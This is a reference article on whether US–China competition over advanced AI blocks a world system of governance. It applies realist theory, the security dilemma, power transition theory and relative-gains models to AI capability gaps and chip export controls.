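# Could great-power rivalry over advanced AI prevent a world system of governance?

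## What a world system of governance means, and who the AI rivals are

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and each government regards the other as its main competitor. Advanced AI means today's most capable general-purpose systems and the stronger ones that developers are trying to build. These systems can do harm across borders. For example, a model that helps someone break into computer networks is as useful against a hospital abroad as against one at home. This is a reason to want rules for all states, but the competition between the United States and China gives reason to doubt that such rules will come.

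How much great-power rivalry over advanced AI threatens a world system of governance depends on what form the system would take. The phrase covers any arrangement that makes rules for all states, from a loose institution whose members meet twice a year to a single state with authority over the planet. Rivals who would never accept a world state might find a loose institution useful because of their rivalry.

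### Four levels

It helps to separate four levels. The scale is this reference's own device, not a standard classification, and the examples are invented.

The lowest level is regular consultation, in which governments meet on a schedule and exchange information. For instance, American and Chinese officials might tell each other about serious accidents with AI systems without promising anything about how either country will build them.

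Agreed rules go further because states promise to do certain things or refrain from them. They might promise, for example, to keep AI out of the decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Each state still judges for itself whether it has kept its promises.

Rules backed by inspection and penalties take that judgement away. Suppose a treaty caps the computing power a developer may use to train one model. Foreign inspectors would visit data centres to check, and members would cut off chip supplies to any state that broke the cap.

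In a world state, a global authority would decide which AI systems anyone may train, and it could force the United States or China to comply.

Governments give up more at each step. Consultation takes some officials' time. A promise rules out an option, though a government can still break the promise. Inspection means letting outsiders into the buildings that house a country's most valuable technology, and under a world state a government would give up the right to decide for itself when to use force. So rivals that talk to each other may still refuse inspectors, and the absence of a world state doesn't prove that rivalry has prevented governance.

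A treaty among only the United States and its allies, or only China and its partners, would not be a world system however strict it was, because much of the world would be outside it. Rivalry could leave a good deal of AI governance in place but split it between two blocs with different rules.

### Global governance and a world state

The historian Campbell Craig (2008), in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, described the main division among people who want more authority above the state. Some favour global governance, meaning rules and institutions that states accept while keeping their sovereignty. They expect to solve common problems by gradually strengthening existing bodies, such as the World Trade Organization, and they point to the European Union as a model. The first three levels are all forms of global governance. Others think only a world state would be enough, because looser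 institutions cannot stop a powerful member that has decided to fight. Craig's example is the European Union during the Iraq war, which could do nothing about Britain's part in the invasion because its members had kept control of their own defence. The same objection would apply to an AI inspectorate, which could report that a powerful state had broken the cap on training but would have no force of its own to switch the machines off.

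Craig uses "world government" for both camps. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* uses the term only for all humankind united under one political authority, and treats global governance as the looser alternative. This narrower usage causes less confusion.

The most exact definition of the fourth level comes from the political scientist Alexander Wendt's *Why a World State Is Inevitable* (2003). Following the sociologist Max Weber, Wendt defines a state as an organisation with a monopoly on the legitimate use of organised violence within a society. A world state would hold that monopoly over the whole globe. One can accept this definition without accepting that a world state is inevitable. Legitimacy requires that the people subject to the power see its rule as right, so Wendt excludes armed gangs and despotic empires that rely on coercion alone. On this definition,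 a country that used AI to subdue every other and then ruled by fear would have founded an empire rather than a world state.

Wendt lists three changes that would have to come first:

1. A universal security community. States would stop routinely seeing one another as physical threats and would expect to settle their disputes peacefully.
2. Universal collective security. If some state attacked another anyway, the rest would act as if a threat to one were a threat to all.
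3. Universal supranational authority. The world would need a procedure, legitimate in the eyes of its people, for making binding decisions about organised violence, and states would surrender their sovereignty at least over security.

The third change separates a world state from even a strong alliance, whose members decide for themselves whether to help. But Wendt's world state is less centralised than the name suggests. Countries could keep their own culture, economy and local politics. They could also keep national armies, to which the common authority might subcontract enforcement, and the world state would not need a single leader. A completed European Union extended to the whole world would qualify.

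Craig also warned that the movement for world government could fade again if a new power "(such as China)" rose quickly to balance American strength and set off a new Cold War. Proposals for world government had drawn wide support just after Hiroshima but had largely vanished by the 1950s, once the United States and the Soviet Union had committed themselves to the Cold War. Scholars returned to the idea after that conflict ended. Craig added that success by existing organisations could also weaken the movement, while worsening global problems could make it a serious cause. His forecast concerns the campaign for authority above states, the upper end of the scale. It doesn't imply that consultation or agreed rules would disappear, and the United States and the Soviet Union had both.

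### Anarchy, and two views of it

In international relations, anarchy means that no authority above states can enforce rules on them. It does not mean disorder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hobbes, the seventeenth-century philosopher of sovereignty, considered leagues between sovereign states lawful and profitable while they lasted. The first three levels can all exist under anarchy, and only a world state would end it.

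A great power is a state strong enough that no other state can coerce it without serious harm to itself. The United States and China both qualify, so the penalties at the third level are harder to arrange than they look. A coalition that punishes a small state for breaking a treaty loses little, but its members would suffer badly if they cut off trade with China or the United States.

Realists hold that states under anarchy must provide for their own security, and that conflict and the threat of war therefore never go away. They think a world state is unachievable because states value their sovereignty too much to give it up.

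Liberals accept that anarchy exists but argue that institutions, trade and democratic government can still lead states to cooperate. Most of them think a world state is unnecessary and favor international institutions with real authority over particular problems.

Neither school, then, expects the fourth level. On AI, they disagree about the middle of the scale, namely whether the two leading powers would follow rules that constrain them and whether they would let anyone check that they do.

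### The contest in late 2026

In *The AI Balance of Power*, a 2026 Council on Foreign Relations analysis, Adam Segal calls the AI world "currently bipolar". By his count, the United States produced 40 notable models in 2024, China 15 and Europe three. Middle powers such as India, Japan, South Korea and the Gulf states hope for an advantage in one part of the industry, perhaps data centres or energy, but Segal doubts they can ever catch up if building models remains so expensive.

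The United States leads in advanced AI, and China is second. Epoch AI, a research institute that combines many tests into one index of general capability, found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The comparison covers models only up to December 2025.

Estimates of how far Chinese models trailed American ones in 2026 disagree, largely because they measure different things. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models for the American government. Earlier in 2026, it estimated that V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was about eight months behind the leading American systems on nine tests, which ranged from cyber tasks to mathematics. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, covered a model that Z.ai, another Chinese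 company, had released in June. GLM-5.2 matched an OpenAI model from December 2025 overall and an Anthropic model from February 2026 on cyber tasks. Measured by release date, it was about six months behind overall and four months behind on cyber tasks.

Other researchers compare open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, with closed ones. This only roughly approximates a comparison of China with the United States, since some Chinese models are closed and some open ones are American, but the strongest open models of 2026 were mostly Chinese. Epoch AI found that open models have lagged by an average of four months in general capability since January. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind Firefox and an advocate of open models, estimated a lag of about 4.4 months, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Its estimate is based on the length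 of tasks, measured in human working time, that models can complete half the time. The lag is longer in cyber capability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts the best open model, GLM-5.3, at the level the leading closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

Two reports from the autumn seem to contradict each other about how far Chinese models trail American ones. In October, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026), an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese models only 3 per cent behind their American rivals, down from 15 per cent earlier in the year. He used LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles on which DeepSeek scored 81.1 and Anthropic 83.4. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* used a different index, from the firm Artificial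 Analysis, on which the best American model stood at 65 by late November and the best Chinese one at 47. It warned that the lag could reach nine months.

CAISI's results help explain the contradiction. On a public set of graduate-level science questions, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 95.5. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model must rewrite software in another programming language, they scored 41.7 and 78.0. Developers can tune a model to a public test, and a test no longer separates good models once they all score above 90. The harder, private test is probably the better measure of the gap between the leading models, though CAISI wrote it and belongs to one of the two competing governments. Most of this evidence fits a lag of four to nine months, which is a real lead but a short one on which to base rules for the world without China's consent.

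Chinese models are also used more widely than their test scores alone would suggest, because they are cheap. Fortune (2026) reported that at one point in mid-July, all five of the most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among AI models, came from Chinese companies. Rules that bound only American developers would leave out much of the AI that people use.

The American advantage is clearer in chips. Training and running large models requires clusters of specialised processors, and in May 2025 the United States had about 75 per cent of the world's cluster performance and China 15 per cent, according to Segal. The most sought-after processors come from Nvidia, an American company, but the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactures them, so the supply also depends on an island that Beijing claims. Washington restricts sales of these processors to China. China's main alternative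 is Huawei, whose forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, against 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. The same report says that the Chinese developer Zhipu is delaying releases because it lacks advanced chips. But the food-delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a model with 1.6 trillion parameters entirely on Chinese-made processors. If that is true, the shortage slows Chinese developers but does not stop them.

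Both governments say they want to lead. The White House called its July 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*. In a 2017 plan, China's State Council set a goal of making the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Governments with these aims could still accept common rules, but their officials have a reason to ask whether a proposed rule would slow their own side more than the other.

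China and the United States differ in how much control the state has over the companies developing AI. According to Segal, the Chinese Communist Party sets the long-term strategy and steers private firms towards it, though the firms' interests sometimes differ from the state's. In the United States, companies have most of the money and expertise. The federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024. Segal adds that the leading laboratories understand their systems better than regulators do.

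The relationship between the US government and American AI companies is unsettled. From late 2025 into early 2026, Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk while American forces were using its model, Claude, in operations in Iran. A foreign government negotiating an AI treaty with the United States would have to consider whether Washington could make its own companies comply.

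## Why structural realists expect the competition to continue

Structural realists argue that states compete because of anarchy and the distribution of power, more than because of their own character. On this view, new leaders in Washington or Beijing would not end the contest over AI, because they would face the same pressure to compete as the old ones. Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of an earlier generation, thought states were aggressive because people are, according to a review in VQR. Structural realists drop that premise and argue that even governments that want only safety will compete.

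### Waltz: from self-help to "world civil war"

Kenneth Waltz gave the theory its standard form in *Theory of International Politics* (1979). He started from anarchy, the absence of any authority above states. A government that catches another great power cheating on a treaty therefore has to rely on its own strength, or on allies who may not help. Waltz called this self-help.

Self-help makes states imitate one another. Waltz borrowed the reasoning from economics. Just as a firm that ignores a cheaper way of making its product loses customers, a state that ignores a better way of organising its forces risks losing a war. Successful methods therefore spread, even between governments with opposed ideologies. AI policy shows a hint of this. Segal describes how China has spent a decade on "military-civil fusion", a plan to move technologies with both civilian and military uses quickly into its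 army. He advises Washington to respond by building strong relations with its own AI companies.

States also balance, meaning they try to offset the power of any state that threatens to dominate them. They can do this by arming themselves or forming alliances. China's effort to make its own AI chips while the United States restricts sales looks like balancing, though a government that only wanted a profitable chip industry might do the same.

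Finally, Waltz argued that the prospect of world government would give states reason to prepare for world civil war. To protect its members from one another, a central authority would have to be stronger than any of them, so whoever captured it could dominate the rest. The stronger it was, the more its control would be worth fighting for. Suppose governments set up an agency that alone could run the largest computing clusters. American and Chinese officials would both want to know who appointed the director, where the clusters stood and whose engineers held the passwords, and neither side could safely let the other decide.

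This argument counts much more against a world state than against weaker arrangements. States have no need to fight for control of a body that only hosts meetings. An AI inspectorate is an intermediate case. It could not conquer anyone, but it would hold secrets about every member's data centres, so governments would compete to put their own people in it.

Waltz thought a world of two great powers was more stable than a world of several, because each knows whom to watch and neither depends much on allies. If Segal is right that the AI world is bipolar, Waltz's theory gives some reason to hope that the United States and China will avoid fighting each other, but none to expect them to accept a common authority. According to E-IR, Waltz considered world government highly unlikely.

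After the Cold War, many scholars thought that democracy, economic interdependence and international institutions had made realism obsolete. Waltz argued in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000) that none of the three had transformed the system, since states still had to look after their own security. By the same reasoning, a new technology would change which states are powerful, but they would still have to compete for security. This makes the theory durable but hard to test, because almost any outcome short of a world state is consistent with it.

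### How much power is enough

Structural realists agree about self-help but disagree about when a state should stop seeking power. *The Best Defense*, a review in The National Interest of John Mearsheimer's *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), describes the split in the economist Herbert Simon's terms. Defensive realists think states "satisfice", meaning they stop once they feel reasonably secure. Offensive realists, led by Mearsheimer, think states maximise and keep going until they dominate their surroundings.

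Mearsheimer begins with five assumptions:

1. Great powers are the main actors in world politics, and no authority stands above them.
2. Every great power has some ability to attack others.
3. No state can be certain of another's intentions.
4. Survival is a great power's first goal.
5. Great powers think rationally about how to survive.

Structural realists derive aggression from their assumptions taken together, without assuming that states are greedy or warlike. A government that might be attacked and cannot count on rescue has to plan for a rival whose intentions turn out to be bad. The best protection is to be much stronger than that rival. But nobody can say how much stronger will be enough in 20 years, so a prudent government takes more power whenever the sacrifice is tolerable, and it is safest when no other state is its equal.

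Mearsheimer thinks that oceans prevent any state from dominating the whole world, so great powers aim to dominate their own region and stop others from dominating theirs. He therefore concludes, in a line quoted by VQR, that the world is "condemned to perpetual great-power competition". In a profile from CNAS (2012), a Washington think tank, he plays the part of China for his students, saying that he cannot trust the United States, remembers what Japan did in the twentieth century, and therefore wants to dominate Asia as the Americans have dominated the Western Hemisphere.

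Applied to AI, the argument implies that the United States should try to widen its lead rather than settle for it, and that China should try to erase that lead. Each should also refuse rules that would help its rival more, even if the rules would help everyone (the problem of relative gains).

The argument is weakest where it moves from uncertainty to seeking dominance. A state that does not know a rival's intentions has reason to be cautious, but a bid for dominance can be reckless, because it may frighten the rival into an alliance or an attack it would otherwise have avoided. Snyder (2002), in *Mearsheimer's World*, called the theory a major advance but found its pessimism not fully justified. He thought Mearsheimer gave too little attention to institutions and domestic politics.

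Defensive realists build on the point about frightening rivals. Charles Glaser, one of the best known, argued in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that anarchy is always present, but the pressure it puts on states varies, and so does the appeal of cooperation. A government concerned only with its own safety should compare the risks of an arms race with the risks of an agreement. Sometimes the agreement is safer, and a state that follows the logic of self-help should then choose restraint. Glaser and Mearsheimer start from nearly the same premises but disagree about what makes restraint safe.

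### The security dilemma

Glaser was developing an argument from Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). The dilemma is that many of the things a state does to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states have fewer options of this kind. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy strong enough for that could also blockade Germany and seize its colonies, whatever the British intended.

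The severity of the security dilemma depends partly on what a state loses if it holds back and its rival doesn't. Jervis illustrates this with the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States had enough of a margin to survive even if the Soviet Union moved ahead. Supporters replied, "If we let the Russians get the super first, catastrophe becomes all but certain." People who disagree about slowing AI development often likewise disagree about whether a country could recover from coming second.

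Jervis then asks whether military technology favours attack or defence, and whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones.

#### Attack and defence

Attack has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to defend one's own. Jervis splits this into a question about cost and a question about timing.

The question about cost is how much a state must spend to offset each extra dollar that its rival spends on forces that could attack. Suppose it takes 50 cents. If the rival adds $100 million, the state responds with $50 million, the rival answers with $25 million, and so on, but the total never exceeds $200 million. In general, if each response is *r* times the last increase and *r* is below one, an initial increase of *A* leads to a total of *A*/(1 − *r*). But if it takes $1.50 to offset a dollar, the responses grow from $150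 million to $225 million to $337.5 million, and the race continues until one side runs out of money or gives up.

If striking first gives a state an advantage, each side has to worry that the other will attack out of fear. A crisis can then turn into a war that neither wanted.

Cyber conflict is the natural place to apply these questions to AI, with computer systems in place of territory. A model that finds software flaws helps both intruders and the engineers who repair those flaws. The defender can examine its own code before releasing it, but an attacker may need only one flaw, while the defender has to find many and then persuade hospitals and power companies to install the repairs. A secret flaw is also worthless once someone fixes it, so a government that holds one has some reason to use it soon.

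The recent measurements of cyber skill do not settle whether attackers or defenders benefit more, because both can use a model's ability to find or exploit flaws. The measurements do suggest that a monopoly would be short. On Barry's and CAISI's estimates, defenders with early access would have between four and seven months to make repairs before anyone could download a comparable tool. Such a brief lead weakens the case for racing to get one. Wider access to the tools would also put defenders who are slow to repair their systems at greater risk.

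*Understanding change in times of crises* (He, Wivel and colleagues, 2026) argues that today's military technology favours deterrence and defence, mainly because a state that can retaliate with nuclear weapons after any attack is very hard to conquer. The paper accepts that one power could upset this if it alone obtained a foolproof offensive capability, but considers that unlikely in the near term because advanced technology spreads quickly. The short lag between American and Chinese AI models is some evidence for this view, though it is weaker evidence about military systems, which neither government publishes for testing.

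Beliefs about the offence-defence balance can matter as much as the balance itself. Before 1914, European leaders expected short wars that the attacker would win. Instead, trenches and machine guns gave the defence an overwhelming advantage. Jervis thinks the great powers could have been secure in the first decade of the twentieth century if their leaders had understood the weapons they already had. No war between states with advanced AI on both sides has yet tested leaders' expectations about it. RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) includes a debate over whether the greatest risks lie in the ambiguous period before artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. During that period, governments would have to act on guesses about how far ahead the other side was.

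#### Telling attack from defence

If observers can distinguish defensive weapons from offensive ones, a state can protect itself without threatening anyone. Jervis's example is the missile submarine. In his day, submarine-launched missiles were probably too inaccurate to destroy many military targets, and they could not hunt other submarines. If both superpowers relied on them, each could build as many as it liked and the other would have no military need to respond. But land-based missiles could either retaliate against cities or destroy the other side's missiles in a first strike, and an observer could not tell from their number which purpose their owner had in mind.

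It is hard for a state to tell a rival's civilian AI from its military AI. According to He and Heeks, in *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, people who treat AI as a security problem point out that most advances have both civilian and military uses, that AI is used throughout the economy, unlike nuclear power, and that software is harder to keep inside a border than a missile. From outside, a data centre that trains a model for drug research looks much like one that trains a model for planning air strikes, and the same model might do both.

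Statements by the US and Chinese governments offer little reassurance. The Pentagon's 2023 strategy for adopting AI aims at "decisive superiority on the battlefield for years to come", and China's army is moving towards what it calls "intelligentized warfare". Officials in either government could describe their own plan as a precaution against the other's.

Software repairs come closest to a purely defensive measure, because a developer who publishes one makes users in other countries safer too. But an AI model that finds a flaw for a developer to repair could also find it for an attacker, so a rival that welcomes the repair still has reason to worry about the model.

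Jervis combines his two questions into four possible worlds. In the worst, attack has the advantage and offensive weapons look like defensive ones, so even a peaceful state has to arm like an aggressor. In the safest, defence has the advantage and the weapons are easy to tell apart. If defence has the advantage but the weapons look alike, the dilemma remains, though states can often find levels of arms that satisfy both sides. Jervis thinks most of history has been like this. If attack has the advantage but the weapons are easy to tell apart, peaceful states can at least identify aggressors and get some warning.

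As long as outsiders cannot tell what an AI system is for, AI belongs in the world Jervis considers historically normal if defence has the advantage, and in his worst world if it does not. A reliable way of checking what a data centre is doing would help in either case, as would anything that made computer networks cheaper to defend.

### Will a rising China mean war?

A. F. K. Organski, who originated power transition theory, argued that peace is most secure when one state is clearly dominant, and that the risk of major war rises when a dissatisfied challenger approaches or overtakes it. Waltz thought that a balance between two powers tended to stabilise their relations, so realists disagree about whether a narrowing gap makes war more likely.

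Graham Allison popularised the idea as the "Thucydides Trap", after the historian who blamed the war between Athens and Sparta on Athens's rise and the fear it caused in Sparta. In the passage that He and Heeks quote, Allison says that war between the United States and China in the coming decades is "much more likely than recognized at the moment". AI could increase the risk. If American leaders believed that AI would soon let China overtake them, they might want to act while they were still ahead, and Chinese leaders who expected this would have reason to hurry.

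Allison's critics dispute both his evidence and his description of the rising power. Chan and Hanania, both cited by He and Heeks, each find flaws in how Allison chose his cases. Chan also objects that third countries affect whether a power transition ends in war, and that a rising power need not want to overturn the existing order. Chan and colleagues note that China has so far defended many international institutions while trying, with partial success, to create new ones. They do not rule out a large war over Taiwan, but they think nuclear deterrence and the growing influence of other states make a major war between China and the United States unlikely.

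Their main example of a peaceful transition is the end of the Cold War, which shows that the distribution of power can change dramatically without a great-power war. However, it is an imperfect test of Organski's theory because the challenger collapsed rather than overtaking the leader. Nuclear deterrence is the stronger objection, since it gives both governments an overwhelming reason to avoid war even if one is losing its position. A peaceful transition could still be a poor time to make rules, because each side might wait for better terms.

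### What the theories predict for AI governance

The table applies each theory to the four levels of governance. These are inferences from the theories, not forecasts by the theorists.

| Theory | Regular consultation | Agreed rules | Inspection and penalties | World state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waltz's structural realism | Likely, because rivals want to watch each other | Possible while they suit both powers | Unlikely to bind either great power | No; an attempt would start a struggle for control |
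| Mearsheimer's offensive realism | Likely, partly as a way to learn about the rival | Only rules that cost neither side its position | Only against weaker states | Only through conquest, which is very unlikely |
| Defensive realism | Likely | Likely where defence has the advantage or rules can single out attack | Possible if inspectors can check compliance without exposing weaknesses | No |
| Power transition theory | Possible, but fragile as the gap closes | The leader defends its rules and a dissatisfied challenger seeks new ones | Works mainly while one power is dominant | No; dominance by one state at most |

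A hotline between Washington and Beijing, or a joint statement about keeping AI away from nuclear launch decisions, would therefore not refute any of them. Strict rules inside an American or Chinese camp would not either, since Mearsheimer expects each great power to build such "bounded orders".

Only strong forms of governance would count as evidence against Waltz's theory. The clearest evidence would be the United States and China both accepting an authority that neither controlled, and continuing to obey it after it ruled against them on something important to their security. Mearsheimer's theory is easier to challenge. It would be in doubt if a government with a clear lead in AI gave up an easy and safe chance to extend that lead without getting an equal concession in return.

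Defensive realism predicts that states' behaviour will vary with conditions, so the theory would fail if both governments came to believe that defence had the advantage, and could check what each other's systems were for, but still raced as hard as before. A defensive realist can always say afterwards that leaders misjudged the balance, so the theory is testable only if someone records what the leaders believed before they acted.

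Power transition theory is probabilistic, so one peaceful transition would not refute it. It would count against the theory if relations between the United States and China grew calmer as China drew level, especially if the worst crises came while the United States was far ahead.

### The criticism of "AGI realism"

In *Situational Awareness* (2024), the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner used the name "AGI realism" for the view that superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, is a matter of national security and that America must lead in building it. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that he massively favours one nation's security over humanity's. It draws on securitisation theory, which holds that political actors turn an issue into a security threat by persuading others to treat it as one. If so, leaders have some choice about whose security they say AI threatens.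 They could present it as a danger to everyone and consider a pause, but Aschenbrenner presents it as a contest his own country has to win.

The critics also worry that talk of a contest helps to create one. He and Heeks reviewed 62 academic publications on the "AI cold war" and found authors who argued that the phrase exaggerates Chinese capabilities and helps technology companies resist regulation. Such exaggeration has a precedent in the Cold War, when American officials based policy on a "bomber gap" and then a "missile gap", both of which turned out to be fictional.

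A realist can accept that record and still answer the main charge. Under anarchy, nobody has the job of protecting humanity as a whole. A president who slowed American AI development for the world's sake would be relying on Chinese leaders to do the same, with no court to turn to if they didn't. Neither government can decide alone that AI is not a security matter if the other is already putting it to military use. On this account, putting national security first is a description of how governments behave, and a plan that requires them to behave differently will probably fail. Some realists, including Morgenthau, still came to think that a world state was necessary in the nuclear age.

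This answer defends the premise of AGI realism better than it defends the policy. Waltz's theory implies that a bid for an overwhelming American lead would provoke China to balance against it, and Jervis's implies that the bid could leave Americans less safe. *Against Racing to AGI* makes a similar case from self-interest. It argues that racing would increase nuclear instability and undermine safety research, and that the winner might not be able to dominate the losers. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan for America and its allies to win the race is against US national security interests. A defensive realist could agree with both without putting humanity's security above America's. An offensive realist would ask what happens if the United States holds back and China does not.

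## Relative gains: refusing an agreement that benefits both sides

Even if China held back and inspectors could prove it, the United States might refuse an AI agreement if it expected China to gain more. This is the problem of relative gains, and it can stop an agreement even when neither side expects the other to cheat.

Joseph Grieco made the best-known version of this argument in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), an attack on liberal theorists who thought institutions could help states cooperate. He called states "defensive positionalists" that care less about maximising their own gains than about stopping others from improving their relative position, because nothing under anarchy prevents a stronger partner from turning on them later. In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Lieshout quotes Grieco's conclusion that a state will stay out of an arrangement that favours its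 partners even if this means giving up "large absolute gains".

### Grieco's formula

Grieco expressed the value that a state puts on an agreement as

U = V − k(W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its rival's gain and k is its sensitivity to the gap between them. Grieco assumed that k is always above zero, even between allies. The state accepts if U is positive and refuses if U is negative.

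In a hypothetical case, two states, A and B, are considering a joint limit on the size of AI training runs. Both would gain from fewer accidents, but B is behind and would also gain time to catch up. A would gain 6 and B would gain 10 (the numbers are invented). To value the deal, A subtracts k times the gap between these gains from its own gain. If k is 0.5, A values the deal at 6 − 0.5 × 4 = 4 and accepts. If k is 2, A values it at 6 − 2 × 4 = −2 and refuses, although it would be better off in absolute terms. A refuses if k is above 1.5, its own gain divided by the gap.

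The formula also gives the most that A will let B gain, which is (1 + 1/k) times A's own gain. At k = 0.5, B can gain up to three times as much as A. At k = 2, the limit falls to one and a half times as much, and as k rises further, it approaches A's own gain.

Lieshout noticed that Grieco's formula does not match his written claim that a state refuses whenever its partner gains more. In Lieshout's example, a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7. The formula gives 25 − 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, which is above zero, so the state accepts a very unequal deal. Lieshout thought this made the formula a poor picture of realism. But states do sign agreements that help their partners more, and the formula can describe them. Grieco's written claim is the extreme case in which k is very large.

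His other objection is more damaging. The formula measures a deal from zero, but a government compares it with what it expects to happen without a deal. A state facing imminent destruction by an enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more. Likewise, if A expected an unlimited AI race to leave it at −5 on the same scale, it should take the deal worth −2. So two officials who are equally suspicious of China could disagree about a treaty because one thinks the race itself is more dangerous than the other does.

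Side payments can also make a deal acceptable. If B transfers 2 to A, each ends up with 8, the gap disappears and A accepts however large k is. A smaller transfer may be enough. At k = 2, a transfer of 0.4 makes A indifferent between accepting and refusing, because A then has 6.4 and B has 9.6, and twice the gap of 3.2 equals A's gain. The two governments would haggle over the amount, but as long as they can divide the gains, a concern for relative gains doesn't rule out agreement.

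The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) argues that anything important enough to fight over is divisible, so a larger share for one side always means a smaller share for the other. In 1993, for example, China and India reaffirmed the existing line on their disputed border. India got less than it wanted, and any goodwill that followed did not change the division. On this view, all states bargain over relative shares, and the old debate about whether they pursue absolute or relative gains is mostly about assumptions.

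AI makes the gains harder to divide. If a limit on training gives B time to catch up, B cannot return any of that time. It could compensate A in another way, perhaps with guaranteed supplies of minerals or a limit on its own missiles, but the two governments would have to agree on what A's lost lead was worth. A would also want the compensation to last as long as B's advantage did.

### When the gap matters

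Grieco's formula does not explain why k is high in one relationship and low in another. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, tried to explain this by the constraints states face rather than by their preferences. A government worries about a rival's larger gain when the rival could use that advantage against it militarily at an acceptable cost. If war is too costly to be worth starting, the government can accept an agreement that gives the rival more. Many of the differences between realists and liberals then become special cases of one model in which the cost of using force varies.

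Nuclear weapons should therefore lower k between the United States and China, because a somewhat richer China still could not conquer the United States, which could destroy it in return.

Military power can also be useful without a war. Fearon (2018), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms also affect how they settle other disputes. If AI improved China's forces, for instance, China might get more of what it wanted in the South China Sea because the other claimants expected to lose a fight. In Fearon's model, paying for deterrence also makes peace less valuable to the state that pays. Its rival then has more reason to fear an attack and has to arm as well, which in turn gives the first state more reason to fear an attack. This can happen even when each side knows what the other wants,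 whereas the usual account of the security dilemma relies on uncertainty about the other side's aims.

Morrow (1997), in *When Do "Relative Gains" Impede Trade?*, replied to Grieco's side that the state with the smaller gain can arm too. If A gains 6 and B gains 10, as before, and B spends a fifth of its gain on weapons, A can match those 2 units and keep 4. B would have to spend 60 per cent of its gain before A used up its own gain by matching it. That assumes one unit of A's spending offsets one of B's. If A needed 1.5 units to offset each of B's, as in the more dangerous of Jervis's arms races, 40 per cent would be enough. Morrow concluded that relative gains should not block trade even between rivals.

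This argument is convincing for soybeans but less so for advanced chips. A buyer can use a large share of its imported chips directly for military or cyber work. The seller receives money, but may not be able to use it to regain its lead quickly if chip factories are already running at full capacity.

### Two rivals or many

The number of states may matter as well. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that relative gains impede cooperation between two states but matter much less as more take part. If A refuses the deal and a third state, C, makes it with B instead, A falls behind both, so even a government that cares only about its rank has a reason to accept. Snidal allowed that relative gains could still affect who cooperates with whom when a few states are much more important than the rest.

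In Grieco, Powell and Snidal's *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993), Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of confronting it. Snidal answered with another proof that did not use the disputed assumptions. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but incomplete. In *Relative Gains Concerns when the Number of States in the International System Increases* (2003), Mosher argued that the case that more states weaken relative-gains concerns still relied on two hidden and inaccurate assumptions. Lieshout points out that larger groups also make cheating harder to notice.

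Liberman (1996), in *Trading with the Enemy*, applied similar reasoning to the world after the Cold War. He predicted that security fears about relative gains would not hinder economic cooperation, partly because, with several great powers and shifting alliances, each would gain little by cutting trade with any one of the others. He also expected relative gains from trade to be small between the countries that most threatened each other. Neither condition describes AI well today, because only two powers lead the field and trade in advanced chips between them could shift the balance considerably.

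Snidal's reply applies to some AI agreements more than others. According to He and Heeks, the picture of a contest between two powers misrepresents how AI capabilities are spread around the world. Many countries could usefully take part in an agreement on how to report accidents, and any that stayed out would miss the benefits. But a limit on the largest training runs would mainly bind the United States and China, and no third state could take either one's place. Relative gains would be a serious obstacle to such a limit even if Snidal is right about larger groups.

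Powell's condition is harder to apply because it depends on what AI will be able to do. Today, nuclear deterrence and a lag of only a few months between American and Chinese models make it unlikely that either country could use its gains to win a war without heavy losses. But an official who expects a later system to give its owner a decisive advantage would set k much higher. For AI, k rests largely on a forecast, so two governments with the same evidence could reasonably choose different values.

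### Chip export controls

American restrictions on chip sales are a good test of Grieco's prediction because they cost the United States revenue. A sale benefits both sides, since the seller gets money and the buyer gets computing power. If Washington blocks the sale because China would gain more, it is behaving as Grieco predicted. According to He and Heeks, the stated aim of the restrictions was to counter China's military capabilities and offensive cyber operations.

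In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said that America had to maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced chips. The older policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. In October, the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of the most powerful AI chips, including Nvidia's A100 and H100, and of the equipment for making advanced chips.

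The rules limited both a chip's computing performance and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by selling versions with slower connections, the A800 and H800, in China. In October 2023, Washington restricted those chips too, using a new measure based mainly on processing power, and Nvidia designed a weaker chip, the H20, to fit under the new limit. In December 2024, the department added controls on the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need.

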